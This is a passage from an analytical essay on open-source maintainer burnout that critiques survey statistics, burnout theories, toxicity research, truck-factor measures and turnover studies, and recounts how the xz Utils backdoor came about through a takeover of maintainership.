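These are shares of maintainers. The share of *projects* with a single maintainer should be higher, because a project with five maintainers has five chances of appearing in the survey. If each respondent had only one project, the late-2022 answers would imply that roughly three quarters of projects had a single maintainer. Most respondents had several projects, so this is only a rough indication. A sole maintainer also has no colleague to check their changes. Version 1.0 of SLSA, a set of security standards for software, dropped the requirement for two-person review for this reason.

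### What counts as quitting

Tidelift asked, "Have you quit or considered quitting maintaining a project?" The question had no time limit, so considering it during a bad week ten years ago would count. It also covered quitting any single project, and 84% of the late-2022 respondents maintained more than one. Someone with a dozen packages who once handed one to a friend would count as having quit. In the first survey, 68% of those with many projects had quit or considered quitting one, compared with 59% of all respondents.

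Everyone in the sample still maintained at least one project, so the 22% who had quit had given up one project and either kept or later took on another. The survey missed anyone who had left open source altogether. It therefore can't measure turnover, and the 22% could be well above or below the share of maintainers who eventually leave.

It is unclear how many maintainers in the first survey had quit and how many had only considered it. Grams writes in *Finding #5* (2021) that only "a quarter of them" followed through, which could mean a quarter of all respondents or a quarter of the 59%. For 2024, Lippert reports in *Many open source maintainers quit* that 22% had quit and 38% had considered it. Writers often drop the distinction. For example, Ramaswami writes in *Open source maintainers* (2023), an article for the Linux Foundation, that 59% had considered quitting, but that figure includes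 some who had actually quit.

### The 44% who cited burnout

In late 2022, the most common reasons maintainers gave for quitting or considering it were other priorities in life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%). Respondents could give several reasons. Tidelift writes that it asked this question only of people who had quit or considered quitting, but the accompanying chart gives a base of 265, the number who had answered the previous question.

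The text is almost certainly right, because the next question, about what might have kept these people on their projects, had 153 respondents, which is 58% of 265. The percentages would also be odd if everyone had answered. If 54% of all 265 had cited other priorities, that would be 93% of those with any thought of quitting. The last column of the table below gives the shares as percentages of all 265.

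| Reason | Early 2021, of those who had quit or considered it | Late 2022, of those who had quit or considered it | Late 2022, of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 60% | 54% | 31% |
| Lost interest | 45% | 51% | 29% |
| Burnout | 50% | 44% | 25% |
| Not enough pay | 32% | 38% | 22% |
| Took too much time | 44% | 36% | 21% |
| Overwhelmed by users' demands | 28% | 27% | 16% |

About a quarter of respondents gave burnout as a reason for having quit or considered quitting at some point. This figure doesn't measure how many maintainers are burnt out, because some of that quarter had probably recovered and other respondents may have been burnt out without ever thinking of leaving. Tidelift also let respondents decide for themselves what burnout meant.

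The 44% figure is often misquoted. A forum post is titled *60% of OSS Maintainers Are Unpaid, 44% Report Burnout*, although its text correctly gives 44% as the share who cited burnout as a reason for leaving. Tux Machines' *Free Software Report* (2026) repeats a sentence that puts the 44% right after two figures of 60%, as if all three described the same people. The same survey also found that 44% maintained alone, which adds to the confusion.

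These reasons only moderately support the argument about attention. People cited too little time and too many demands from users, but they cited other priorities and loss of interest more often. The reasons overlap, however. A project is more likely to compete with family if it takes a lot of time, and a maintainer may lose interest because the work has turned into answering strangers.

The answers about what maintainers disliked don't show a growing overload either. Grams reports in *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless* that the share who said the work took too much of their time fell from 31% in 2021 to 21% in late 2022 and 17% in 2024. The share who said it added to their stress rose from 45% to 54%, then fell to 43%, but Tidelift had removed the option "feel underappreciated or like the work is thankless" from the middle survey. Grams thinks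 this caused the jump. If so, removing one option moved the result by about ten points, far more than most of the changes people draw conclusions from in these surveys.

Many maintainers wanted more participation. In late 2022, 75% said that help finding new contributors and users would be valuable, and 69% said the same about help triaging issues and pull requests. Among those who had quit or considered it, 56% said more income might have kept them, and the same share said this about help finding another experienced maintainer to share the work. Maintainers can want both new contributors and relief from triage without contradiction, especially if they hope some newcomers will stay. But a maintainer who is looking for contributors is probably not receiving an overwhelming number of pull requests.

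### Who answered, and who was asking

Tidelift had a commercial interest in the results. When it released the 2024 survey, it led with the finding that paid maintainers follow more security practices than unpaid ones, and its chief executive said that companies could improve their own security by funding maintainers, which was more or less the service Tidelift sold. This is a good reason to be careful with Tidelift's interpretations and choice of questions, but the sample probably biased the figures on pay against its commercial interest.

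Grams's *Who's paying the maintainers?* reports that about 30% of respondents in 2024 were Tidelift partners and 19% reported income from Tidelift. Partners must be a far smaller share of maintainers in general, and they are more likely to receive money. In the first survey, removing them raised the share of respondents with no income from 46% to 57% (Grams 2021, *Finding #1*), which implies that about 16% of partners reported no income. If the same was true in 2024, around 60% of non-partners would have had no income, compared with 47% of all respondents. The surveys therefore probably understate how many maintainers are unpaid.

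It is harder to guess whether the survey overstates or understates thoughts of quitting. Partners tended to maintain more projects, and people with many projects had more often thought of quitting one, but regular income may have given partners a reason to stay. Simmons's invitation also mentioned quitting as one of the survey's topics, which might have attracted people who had something to say about it, but the most overloaded maintainers may not have had time for a survey. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitations and ignored them, so there is no response rate to help estimate these effects.

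The survey gifts also affected who took part. Tidelift sent them anywhere in the world in 2021 but excluded Asia in later surveys, and the share of respondents from Asia fell from 24% to 8% by 2024. Grams acknowledges the effect on geography in *The open source maintainer community is getting grayer* but still concludes that maintainers are getting older, because the share of respondents under 26 fell from 25% to 10%. If the Asian respondents in 2021 were younger than the rest, the change in who could get a gift caused part of that drop.

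There seems to be no Tidelift survey newer than the one from 2024. In *Tidelift joins Sonar*, Fischer (2024) announced an agreement to sell the company to Sonar, which makes tools for checking code. In June 2026 the latest maintainer survey on Sonar's list was still the 2024 one. Sonar's undated post *Maintainer burnout is real* attributes the 58% to "this year's survey", but Grams published the same text under the same title in late 2022. IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026) still relies on the 2024 figures.

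All of Tidelift's data predate the flood of AI submissions in 2025 and 2026. A Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, described in Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), covers that period but focuses on AI.

### Motives, and two other burnout figures

The Linux Foundation and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science ran the Free and Open-Source Software (FOSS) Contributor Survey in 2020. It covered contributors generally, many of whom have no authority to accept changes. Even so, Ramaswami compared it with Tidelift's first survey and found broadly similar results. Slightly over half of respondents in each survey received some pay for their open-source work, and most had full-time jobs. People often left projects because of other personal or professional commitments. Contributors in the FOSS survey spent very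 little time on security issues and had little interest in doing more, which fits the 4% of their time that maintainers told Tidelift they spent on security in 2021.

In both surveys, people ranked learning, creative work and a positive effect on the world above pay. Still, 77% of unpaid maintainers in late 2022 said they would like to be paid. Tidelift asked what maintainers *enjoyed* about the role, so those who were unpaid had little reason to list pay. Only 18% of those earning less than $1,000 a year listed it, compared with 61% of those earning more than $10,000.

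Intel's *Maintainer Burnout is a Problem* gives another figure that often appears beside Tidelift's. It reports that 45% of respondents to Intel's open-source community survey named maintainer burnout as their top challenge. Intel calls this a majority, but it is less than half, though it may have been the most common answer. The survey was aimed at the open-source community, so a respondent could name burnout after watching a colleague struggle or waiting months for a reply. The figure shows how seriously people take the problem, but it is weak evidence of how many maintainers are burned out.

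The other figure, 73%, is the share of software developers who told JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, that they had experienced burnout. JetBrains surveyed developers in general, many of whom write code for an employer and maintain no open-source project. Their burnout may have come from deadlines, managers or layoffs, and the figure would include anyone who had recovered years ago. If burnout is so common among programmers, a high rate among maintainers wouldn't show that maintenance causes it. Showing that would require asking maintainers and similar developers who maintain nothing the same questions, preferably from a standard questionnaire. These percentages also don't show how maintenance might lead to burnout.

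### What the software is worth

Writers often contrast unpaid maintenance with the high value of the software. They usually cite *The Value of Open Source Software* by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), which gives two estimates of the value of widely used open-source code, $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion.

The smaller figure is a replacement cost, or what it would cost to write all of the packages again once. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it by counting the lines of code in each package, using a standard formula to convert them into months of programming, and multiplying those months by programmers' wages.

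For the larger figure, they supposed that each firm using a package had to write its own copy. They multiplied each package's replacement cost by the number of firms that use it and added up the results. For example, a hypothetical package with a replacement cost of $100,000 and 2,000 firms as users would have a value to users of $200 million. Across the whole study, the total value to users is about 2,100 times the total replacement cost.

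Neither figure is a wage owed to maintainers. The replacement cost is an estimate of what it would cost to have programmers write the code today, but employers already paid some of the original programmers a salary to write it. The estimate is also based only on lines of code, so it leaves out review and support, and it would fall if a maintainer simplified the code. Money distributed by lines of code would go to relatively few people, since Ramaswami cites a finding that 136 developers wrote more than 80% of the lines added to 50 leading packages.

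The $8.8 trillion estimate is even less comparable to a wage. If open source disappeared, some firms that used the same date library would share the cost of replacing it, others would buy a commercial version, and a few would do without, so 2,000 firms would not each write their own. The estimate is large because each additional user adds value without adding to the cost of writing the code. Wages normally depend on what it takes to get someone to do the work, and even a well-paid engineer receives only a small part of the value that users get from it.

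One can still argue that fairness requires firms that gain so much to help pay for upkeep. But the estimates don't show how much, because they measure the value of existing code, while upkeep depends on the hours maintainers will spend next year. To budget for those hours, a firm would need to know which of its packages lack a maintainer with enough time, how much work those packages need and what people able to do it would charge.

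## How maintenance work leads to burnout

Psychologists developed the main explanations of burnout for paid jobs. Their findings about demands and rewards apply fairly easily to maintenance, but their findings about control are harder to apply because maintainers nominally have so much of it.

### Demands, control and resources

In the late 1970s, Robert Karasek argued that heavy demands do the most harm to people with little decision latitude, meaning control over what they do at work and how they do it. By this account, a surgeon should suffer less strain than an equally busy call-centre worker because she decides much more. Miranda Heath, a psychologist who studies burnout in open source, discusses Karasek's work in the Sustain podcast episode *Miranda Heath on Altruism & Burnout in Open Source* (2026) and warns that paid maintainers risk burnout too.

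The demands on a maintainer have no upper limit, since any number of strangers can file an issue on the same day. Her control over the work is harder to judge, though she can close every issue, ignore her email or abandon the project without a manager objecting. By Karasek's reasoning, that freedom should make her safer than most employees.

His account therefore fits maintainers only if they have much less control in practice than they do formally. A maintainer may feel unable to refuse a request because other people's programs depend on her, because the user will complain in public, or because nobody else can do the work. If so, a sense of duty both adds to her stress and takes away the control that would otherwise protect her.

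The later job demands–resources model covers more than control. Demands are the parts of a job that require effort, and resources are the parts that help a worker cope or make the work worthwhile. Heavy demands mainly exhaust people, while a lack of resources mainly makes them withdraw. In *Burnout in Open Source*, a talk from early 2026, Heath lists workload, responsibility, unclear expectations, conflict and unfair treatment as demands. Her resources include fair pay, autonomy, social support and chances to learn. Many maintainers lack several of these, since about half earn nothing from their projects and nearly half have no co-maintainer.

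Working alone also makes it hard to recover. An employee on holiday normally leaves urgent work to a colleague, but a sole maintainer who takes two weeks off comes back to two more weeks of issues.

Job stressors predicted burnout only weakly in meta-analyses by Bianchi and colleagues, so these models deserve some caution. Two maintainers who receive the same requests may differ greatly in how burned out they become.

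### Heath's report

Heath's talk draws on a report she finished in 2025. Over five months, she reviewed academic research, analysed what people in open source had written and said about burnout, and interviewed developers. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* reports 57 community texts and seven interviews, although Heath mentioned eight interviews in her talk. Some interviewees had burned out, some had avoided it and some had left open source. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, funded the research through its Open Source Pledge, whose members promise to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ.

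This method works well for finding possible causes of burnout, but not for measuring how much each one contributes. People who burned out are far more likely to write about it than people who had the same workload and were fine, so the texts offer few such cases for comparison. Most of the writers were white men, and Heath expects that marginalised groups face further causes that she missed.

The funder also campaigns for companies to pay maintainers, and Heath lists pay first among her causes and recommendations. She may still be right about pay, which developers had complained about for years, but the order of her list isn't based on measurements.

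### Six causes

Difficulty getting paid harms maintainers in two ways. Developers who can't live on open-source income work a "double shift", with a full-time job by day and their project at night, and lose sleep and time with friends. They also see profitable companies use their code without paying, and feeling unfairly treated is itself associated with burnout. A salary could help with both, but a maintainer who depends on one funder may lose control over what she works on, so Heath suggests spreading funding over several sources. The FOSS United forum's *Opinionated summary of the report on Burnout in Open Source Software Communities* reports Heath's finding that developers with reliable pay often feel too privileged to complain publicly.

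Of the causes of burnout, workload is the most closely tied to the limits of review attention. Maintainers of popular packages described a flood of requests and emails, and many worked alone because they couldn't find capable contributors. A bad report can take up half an hour of a maintainer's time. Heath points out that careless reports take less effort to write than to review, so maintainers come to resent them and to feel that their own time is worth less than other people's.

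The third cause is that maintenance is often unrewarding. People work for money, recognition or enjoyment, and triage often offers none of these. Many developers came to open source for the creative side of coding, but they have less time for it as their projects succeed. Wang and colleagues measured this shift in large projects. Heath thinks AI coding could make it worse, because a machine would do the creative part and people would be left to find errors in code that looks competent.

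Toxic behaviour includes insults, shaming and angry demands for free help. Research on other jobs links burnout to hostile messages and to the pressure to answer them politely. In open source, much of this hostility is public, which adds humiliation. Heath quotes the JavaScript developer James Kyle, who read somebody's rant about his team's work every day and practically stopped looking at issues and pull requests.

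Heath uses the term hyper-responsibility for a problem that affects people who care deeply about their work. Enjoying a job normally protects against burnout, but under high stress, devoted people may ignore signs that they need to slow down. One developer said, "I'm the only person holding this together". Responsibilities can also conflict. Adam Wathan, who created Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages, had laid off most of his staff when he turned down a change that would have made the documentation easier for AI models to read. The documentation helped to sell the paid features that funded the project. Some users accused him of betraying open-source values, and he described himself as a failure. More time for reviewing pull requests would hardly have helped him, because what some users wanted conflicted with what funded the project.

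The last cause is pressure to prove oneself. Developers use their public work to find jobs and earn standing in the community, so stepping back can feel like losing both. Some blamed GitHub for turning contributions into a game with badges and achievements. One developer feared being removed from a project's GitHub organisation, so he kept working until he was no longer able to.

Heath has since stopped listing this cause. The abstract for her early 2026 talk still named all six, but the talk covered only the first five. The abstract by Heath (2026) for a talk scheduled for 9 October lists the same five. She gives no reason for the change. She may have merged pressure to prove oneself with hyper-responsibility because the two overlap, since fear for one's reputation and fear of letting people down both keep a tired maintainer at work. Or she may have needed a shorter talk. Nothing in the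 abstracts suggests that she dropped the sixth cause because of new evidence.

At the same time, she reduced her recommendations from four to three. Sharing out maintenance responsibilities is now one of them, and advocacy for maintainers is now part of strengthening the community.

Heath also describes a "death spiral" in which the causes worsen each other. Exhausted maintainers find it harder to control their emotions and get into more conflicts. Rudeness drives newcomers away and makes issues take longer to resolve, which leaves more work for the people who remain. She adds that businesses may see a hostile community as a risky investment, so money becomes scarcer too. Some research, mostly correlational, supports the links between rudeness and both the loss of newcomers and slower issue resolution. The link to investment is more speculative.

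### How common hostility is

Raman, Cao and colleagues studied one of these causes, hostility, using GitHub records in *Stress and Burnout in Open Source* (2020). They built a classifier, a program that sorts comments into toxic and non-toxic. They collected discussions that maintainers had locked as "too heated" and others in which a maintainer had complained about someone's "attitude". They labelled 386 of these discussions by hand and found at least one toxic comment in 167 of them.

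Programs that detect abusive comments do badly on technical discussions if they were trained on ordinary English, because programmers "kill" processes and "abort" operations without hostility. So when their program flagged a comment, Raman and colleagues replaced words that are unusually common in software with a neutral filler and classified the comment again. Their best version combined an existing politeness detector with Google's detector for abusive comments.

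"Stress and Burnout in Open Source" used a classifier to look for toxic discussions in 1.7 million GitHub issues, all those opened on the second Monday of each month from 2012 to 2018. The classifier flagged about 6 in every 1,000 issues as toxic, and the rate fell over the period. The rate was substantially lower in fifty projects with many company employees than in fifty popular projects without a company behind them. That comparison can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of having a company's name on the project.

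The figure of 6 in 1,000 is rough. The researchers checked 100 flagged issues from a random sample, and only half were toxic, but the classifier also missed 65% of the toxic comments in its test set. Miller, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Did You Miss My Comment or What?*, ran the same classifier on issues from spring 2020 and found that 82 of the 494 flagged issues they checked were toxic. They think the earlier rate is probably too high, and estimate at least 1.3 toxic comments per 1,000.

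Such a low rate can still mean frequent abuse for a busy maintainer. Jeff Geerling, for example, receives 50 to 100 emails a day about issues and pull requests. If each email were a comment and 1.3 in 1,000 were toxic, he would read a toxic one roughly every ten days. The real frequency could be higher, since most of the toxic comments that Miller and colleagues studied came from popular, active projects.

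### What the abuse looks like

Miller and colleagues studied how toxicity in open source differs from abuse elsewhere online. They searched using the classifier, locked discussions, deleted issues and mentions of a code of conduct, because each method misses something different. From the results they chose 100 toxic issues and read them closely. The table shows how they classified the first toxic comment in each issue, with some comments counted more than once.

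| Kind | Issues | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting | 55 | A user mistakes a documented feature for malware and calls the maintainers criminals |
| Entitled | 25 | A user demands a fix as if they had paid for it |
| Unprofessional | 23 | Crude jokes, probably not meant to hurt anyone |
| Arrogant | 21 | Someone talks down to another person in a technical argument |
| Trolling | 17 | A user proposes a change that deletes all the code |

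Miller and colleagues' sample contained no overt hate speech, which is common on Twitter, and about half of the comments had no swearing. Entitlement stood out because earlier studies hadn't found it to be a common problem on other platforms. It seems to arise because users get both the software and the support for free, which is unusual. The less popular projects had no entitled comments, perhaps because users expect less of those projects.

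Anonymous trolls were a small part of the problem. New accounts wrote 13 of the comments, while people who had filed issues before but never contributed public code wrote 39. Another 19 came from people who had contributed to the project, usually in reply to a demand or complaint. This fits Heath's claim that worn-out maintainers lash out. However, this last group included anyone who had ever contributed code to the project, and the researchers had no way to tell who was burned out.

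Toxic comments also take up review capacity. In 58 of the 100 cases, maintainers or others tried to discuss the problem behind the comment. The discussion turned constructive in 32 of them and escalated in 19. Patience therefore often helps the project, but it tires people, and maintainers can't delete an issue about a real fault just because its author is rude.

Miller and colleagues chose not to interview the people involved because recalling the abuse could cause them more stress. As a result, they could see how maintainers replied but not how much harm the comments did. They also selected the 100 cases they studied, so their figure of 55% for insulting comments may not hold for toxicity across GitHub.

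### Whether volume alone is enough

The simplest explanation for maintainer burnout is that maintainers get too many requests. Maintainers can burn out even without hostility or a lack of appreciation, and a case of this kind best supports the explanation. In Red Hat's *What's The Recipe For Burnout?*, a podcast host describes the former maintainer of Foam, a note-taking tool that became very popular in 2020. The maintainer loved talking with users, and venture capitalists were asking to invest millions of dollars, but he still burned out and stepped away.

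But he also "never said no", according to the host, so even this case involves both volume and a failure to refuse. Heath describes developers who avoid burnout by refusing some work. They ignore reports that don't include an example reproducing the fault, and put no more effort into reviewing code than its author put into writing it. They may receive as many requests as the people who burn out, but they treat fewer of them as obligations, as one would expect from Karasek's account.

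Other people left for reasons that had little to do with the length of their review queue. Miller and colleagues describe four senior members of the Perl community who stepped down because of problems in the community, one of whom blamed "continuous bullying and hostility". Kyle found it hard to stay motivated because of the daily rants.

Tidelift's 2022 survey also suggests that volume doesn't fully explain burnout, because many maintainers don't seem to attribute theirs to too many requests. Among maintainers who had quit or considered quitting, 44% gave burnout as a reason but only 27% said that users' demands had overwhelmed them. At least 17% therefore cited burnout without citing users' demands, which is more than a third of those who cited burnout. Some of them may have chosen the separate answer about time, so this doesn't rule out overwork.

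Isolation is harder to separate from workload. *How I recognize and prevent burnout in open source* describes rarely seeing colleagues in person and finding online tools a poor substitute. It's FOSS adds that working at a distance makes conflict within teams more likely and harder to repair. But some isolation is partly a result of workload, because a second shift leaves maintainers no time for friends.

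More requests also make the work less meaningful, because maintainers spend more time on triage and less on coding. Hostility grows with volume too. If a fixed share of comments is toxic, twice as many comments bring twice as much abuse. This could also explain why people talked more about burnout even though Raman and colleagues found that the *rate* of toxicity was falling. If the number of issues grew faster than the rate fell, maintainers received more abuse in total.

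So volume probably causes much of its harm by making other problems worse. It is therefore more important than the survey answers suggest, and two projects with the same queue can affect their maintainers very differently. The load ρ, which compares incoming review work with available hours, can show that a project is falling behind but not whether its maintainer feels guilty about it.

### The missing measurements

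None of the widely quoted percentages, including the 73% that Heath cites, comes from giving maintainers a standard burnout questionnaire. Studies that use a validated scale on maintainers seem to be rare or nonexistent, so nobody can say with much confidence whether a tenth or a half of maintainers are burned out.

These six causes are also less certain than the list suggests. Cynicism is part of burnout, so a burned-out maintainer may read a blunt message as an attack when it would not have bothered her a year earlier. A survey that asks about hostility and burnout at the same time would therefore find them correlated whichever came first. Recall may also be unreliable among maintainers who have already quit, because they have a reason to look for an explanation.

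A useful study would give the same maintainers a standard burnout questionnaire several times and compare their scores with records of what their projects received in between. It would need to include maintainers who stay and feel fine. It could then test whether burnout rises after a surge in pull requests, and whether this happens to maintainers who are paid, share the work or readily say no.

*Modeling Developer Burnout with GenAI Adoption* (2025) used the job demands–resources model in a survey of 442 developers, and researchers could survey maintainers in a similar way. Raman and colleagues showed that public records can provide data on hostility without asking stressed people to relive it. In 2020 they listed how common burnout is among open-source contributors and what causes their stress as open questions.

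Funding is one reason progress has been slow. Heath did her research in her free time alongside a PhD. *The Software Stewardship Lab* (2026) announces a Scottish non-profit, with Heath on its board, that will study maintainers' wellbeing among other subjects. One of its directors writes that short grants favour snapshots and that each new grant pays for much of the same data collection again. Heath's follow-up study looks at AI coding, including where it might relieve burnout and where it makes burnout worse.

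## How projects lose maintainers and what happens next

When a maintainer burns out, the loss to the project depends largely on who else knows the code. The truck factor is an attempt to measure that risk in advance.

### Computing a truck factor

The best-known method comes from Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*. It starts from a project's history of saved changes and scores how well each developer knows each file:

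DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

DOA stands for degree of authorship. FA is 1 for the developer who created the file and 0 for everyone else. DL is the number of changes the developer being scored has made to the file, and AC is the number other people have made. Creating a file therefore counts as much as almost seven later changes, while other people's changes lower the score only slowly. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software.

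Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it five times, while Ben has changed it ten times and Cleo once. Ana scores 4.41, Ben 4.31 and Cleo 2.57. To count as an author, a developer needs a score of at least 3.293 that is also more than 75% of the highest score for that file, so Ana and Ben are authors and Cleo isn't.

The program then removes the developer with the most files and repeats this until more than half of the files have no author. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. For example, in a project with ten files, Ana is an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 5 to 8, and Cleo of files 9 and 10. Removing Ana leaves only files 1 to 4 without an author, because Ben is also an author of files 5 and 6. Removing Ben next leaves eight files without an author, so the program stops, and the truck factor is two.

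Avelino and colleagues applied this to 133 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor was one in 34% of them and two in another 31%. Linux had the highest, 57, even without its many hardware drivers.

The result depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing programs on Macs, includes thousands of short installation recipes by different people. Its truck factor is 250 with the recipes and 2 without them. The date library moment had a truck factor of 19, probably for a similar reason. Many of its files each cover one human language, and a speaker of that language can write such a file without knowing the rest of the code.

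### What the number leaves out

Avelino and colleagues also asked developers whether losing the people on the list would cause trouble. Developers of 30 projects agreed at least partly. Those of 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought somebody else could take over.

Projects with a truck factor of one can have different outcomes after losing their main developer. homebrew-cask, an extension of Homebrew, had lost its main author but was doing fine. One of its developers credited good documentation and colleagues who were willing to teach newcomers. PocketHub, an Android app for using GitHub, fared worse. A GitHub employee was the author of 78% of its files, and after GitHub stopped maintaining the app, the few remaining volunteers made only a handful of commits a month.

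The formula also tends to keep founders on its list after they become less active. Developers of six projects objected that other people now did the work of those listed.

The score covers only people who change files, which is a more serious problem for an overloaded project. Someone who has reviewed every pull request for five years but written none of the code has no score, even though she may be the only person who remembers why the project rejected a certain design. Most of what maintainers do in large projects isn't coding, so the score leaves out much of their work.

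The truck factor doesn't account for permissions either. In the example, Cleo knows two files out of ten, so her departure would barely affect the algorithm's result. But if only she has the password for publishing releases, nobody can send users a fix under the project's name after she leaves. Ben may know the code well but not want to answer strangers' questions about it. The truck factor counts him as protection against Ana's departure, although he might leave as soon as he takes over her job.

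### Who leaves and why

In *Evolutionary Trends of Developer Coordination*, core developers were commonly five to ten times less likely than peripheral developers to disappear from one period to the next. The risk for core developers ranged from 0.5% in QEMU, a hardware emulator, to about 12% in Rails, a web framework.

Many core developers who stop contributing later return. *Myth* (2024), a study of how projects lose their core developers, summarises earlier research on 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break. Of these developers, 45% stopped completely for at least a year. Someone who had abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. In a survey for *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021), about 80% of the reasons core developers gave for breaks and returns were personal, such as a change of job, and about 20% related to the community.

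The most detailed evidence on complete departures comes from Miller, Widder and colleagues (2019), in *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?* (FLOSS is another name for open-source software). They looked for people who had made at least 100 commits in each of three consecutive half-years and then at most five in the next. They wrote to 702 such people with one open question about why they had cut back, and received 151 usable answers. Respondents could give several reasons, and these were among the most common.

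| Reason | Respondents |
|---|---|
| New job that doesn't support open source | 37 |
| Changed role or project | 25 |
| Lost interest in open source | 24 |
| No time, for personal reasons | 23 |
| Left a job in which they contributed | 16 |
| Lack of support from peers | 16 |

Changes at work dominate the list, and few answers resemble the burnout literature's accounts of overloaded maintainers. This is partly because the sample consists of active contributors, not all of whom had to review other people's work, and leaves out anyone who gradually stopped contributing over several years, as a tired maintainer might. People also tend to give socially acceptable reasons for quitting. It is easier to tell a researcher "I got a new job" than "I couldn't stand the users any more", even when both are true.

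Miller and colleagues therefore checked the answers against public records. They compared 103 of the people who had left with 103 similar people who had stayed, using their online CVs to see who had recently started or ended a job or course of study. Such a change multiplied the risk of leaving by 2.48. People who worked mainly during office hours, and so were more likely to be paid, also had a higher risk of leaving. Paid contributors can give a project many more hours of review, but the project may lose those hours when their employer changes its plans.

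The people who stay longest also tend to have a financial reason. Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, looked up the ten most persistent developers of each of five large projects. Only 2 of the 50 worked in their spare time with no direct or indirect financial interest. Most of the others worked for the company behind the project or for one that used it, or sold their expertise as consultants. Small hobby projects surely look different, but long service without pay seems to be rare in large ones.

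### What departures do to the code

Foucault and colleagues then asked whether turnover makes software worse. They divided each project into modules, compared consecutive six-month periods, and counted the bugs developers later fixed in each module relative to its size. At any time, at least 80% of the developers were either newcomers or about to leave, and only 8% to 19% of newcomers stayed into a second period.

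Modules where newcomers had written more code needed more bug fixes, clearly so in three of the five projects. Work by people who then left showed no significant link in any of them. These results don't establish that newcomers damage software or that departures are harmless. The paper's abstract claims a negative effect of newcomers, but modules where long-standing developers had been busy also needed more fixes, clearly so in four of the projects. Perhaps busy modules have more bugs, whoever works on them. The researchers tried to separate these explanations with a statistical model and couldn't. They also cite a study of a company's software project in which departures lowered quality and newcomers had no effect.

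Bug counts would also leave out the slower work of maintaining code that nobody understands. In *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016) cite earlier research that found people who take over abandoned code are less productive and make more mistakes. To measure how much code a project can expect to lose when people leave, they borrowed methods that banks use to estimate possible financial losses. They counted a file as abandoned once at least 90% of the people who owned lines in it had left.

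For a project at the communications company Avaya, Rigby and colleagues found a median loss of 130 files and a mean of 209. In the worst 5% of cases, the average loss was 797 files. A project that plans for a typical departure can therefore be badly unprepared when someone who wrote a lot of its code leaves. In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard describe understanding the code left behind as a burden on successors, who have to work out the design decisions for themselves. In an open-source project, that work takes time that could otherwise go to review.

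### How often projects recover

In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects, of which 57% had a truck factor of one and 25% a truck factor of two. At some point, 315 of the projects (16%) had lost all of their truck-factor developers. Most of these losses (59%) happened in a project's first two years.

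Of those 315 projects, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning that somebody new learned enough of the code to join the list. In 86% of the recoveries only one person did so, which often left the project as fragile as before. Nearly two thirds of these new maintainers appeared within a year, and few appeared after the second. About half of the recovered projects relied entirely on people who had already contributed, while newcomers helped the rest recover. This is direct evidence that the supply of contributors matters for survival even when extra pull requests don't raise output.

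The 16% leaves out projects where all commits stopped when a sole maintainer left, and the 41% probably overstates a project's chances of surviving. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent commit. If a sole maintainer stops and nobody else ever commits, the maintainer's last commit is also the project's most recent one, so this method misses the loss. There is a smaller error in the other direction. Some of the developers counted as gone were only on a long break, since 18% of truck-factor developers had at some point gone more than a year between commits and then come back.

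*Myth* found a much higher figure in a broader sample. 89% of its more than 36,000 projects had lost their core team at least once, and most relied on a single core developer. Avelino and colleagues started from the 500 most popular projects in each of six programming languages, which probably explains much of the difference.

Avelino and colleagues also surveyed the rescuers, and 33 replied. About half had stepped in because they used the software, and 41% said that friendly, active owners or members had helped them. The most common obstacles were lack of time (seven people) and difficulty getting access to the main repository (five). Some of those five were waiting for permission from maintainers who had already disappeared. Maintainers can spare their successors this problem by handing over access before they are exhausted, provided they pick the right person.

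### How xz Utils found a new maintainer

xz Utils is a set of tools for compressing data that almost every Linux system includes. Lasse Collin had maintained it for well over a decade, more or less alone and without pay, when someone using the name Jia Tan began to send small, useful patches in late 2021.

In the spring of 2022, people little known in the project began to complain on its mailing list. One of them, under the name Jigar Kumar, wrote that patches were waiting too long and that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Another, Dennis Ens, urged Collin to hand over part of the work. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. He added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Many people who have since read the messages suspect that the complaints were part of the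 attack, but nobody has proved who was behind any of these names.

Jia Tan kept contributing. By early 2023 they could merge changes directly, and that March they published a release. In February 2024 Jia Tan hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. That month's release package also contained a script that was not in the public repository. The script built the hidden code into the compression library. On some Linux systems the program that handles remote logins loads this library, so anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands on those machines.

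The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems when Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the code reached most users.

In *Sunsetting Jazzband*, Leidel (2026) says the xz case shows what can happen when a lone maintainer burns out and someone malicious takes his place. Collin wrote of mental health, not burnout, but the rest of the description fits. The case is uncomfortable because nearly everything he did was what a tired maintainer should do. He admitted he was short of time, gave more responsibility to someone who had done good work for months, and shared access before he disappeared. The truck factor for xz would, if anything, have improved as Jia Tan learned more of the code.

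Collin had no trusted colleague who could have judged the newcomer or checked the release package. This lack of help was why he needed a successor, and it also made one hard to vet. One attack is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and most people who rescue projects are presumably honest.

### Two projects that closed

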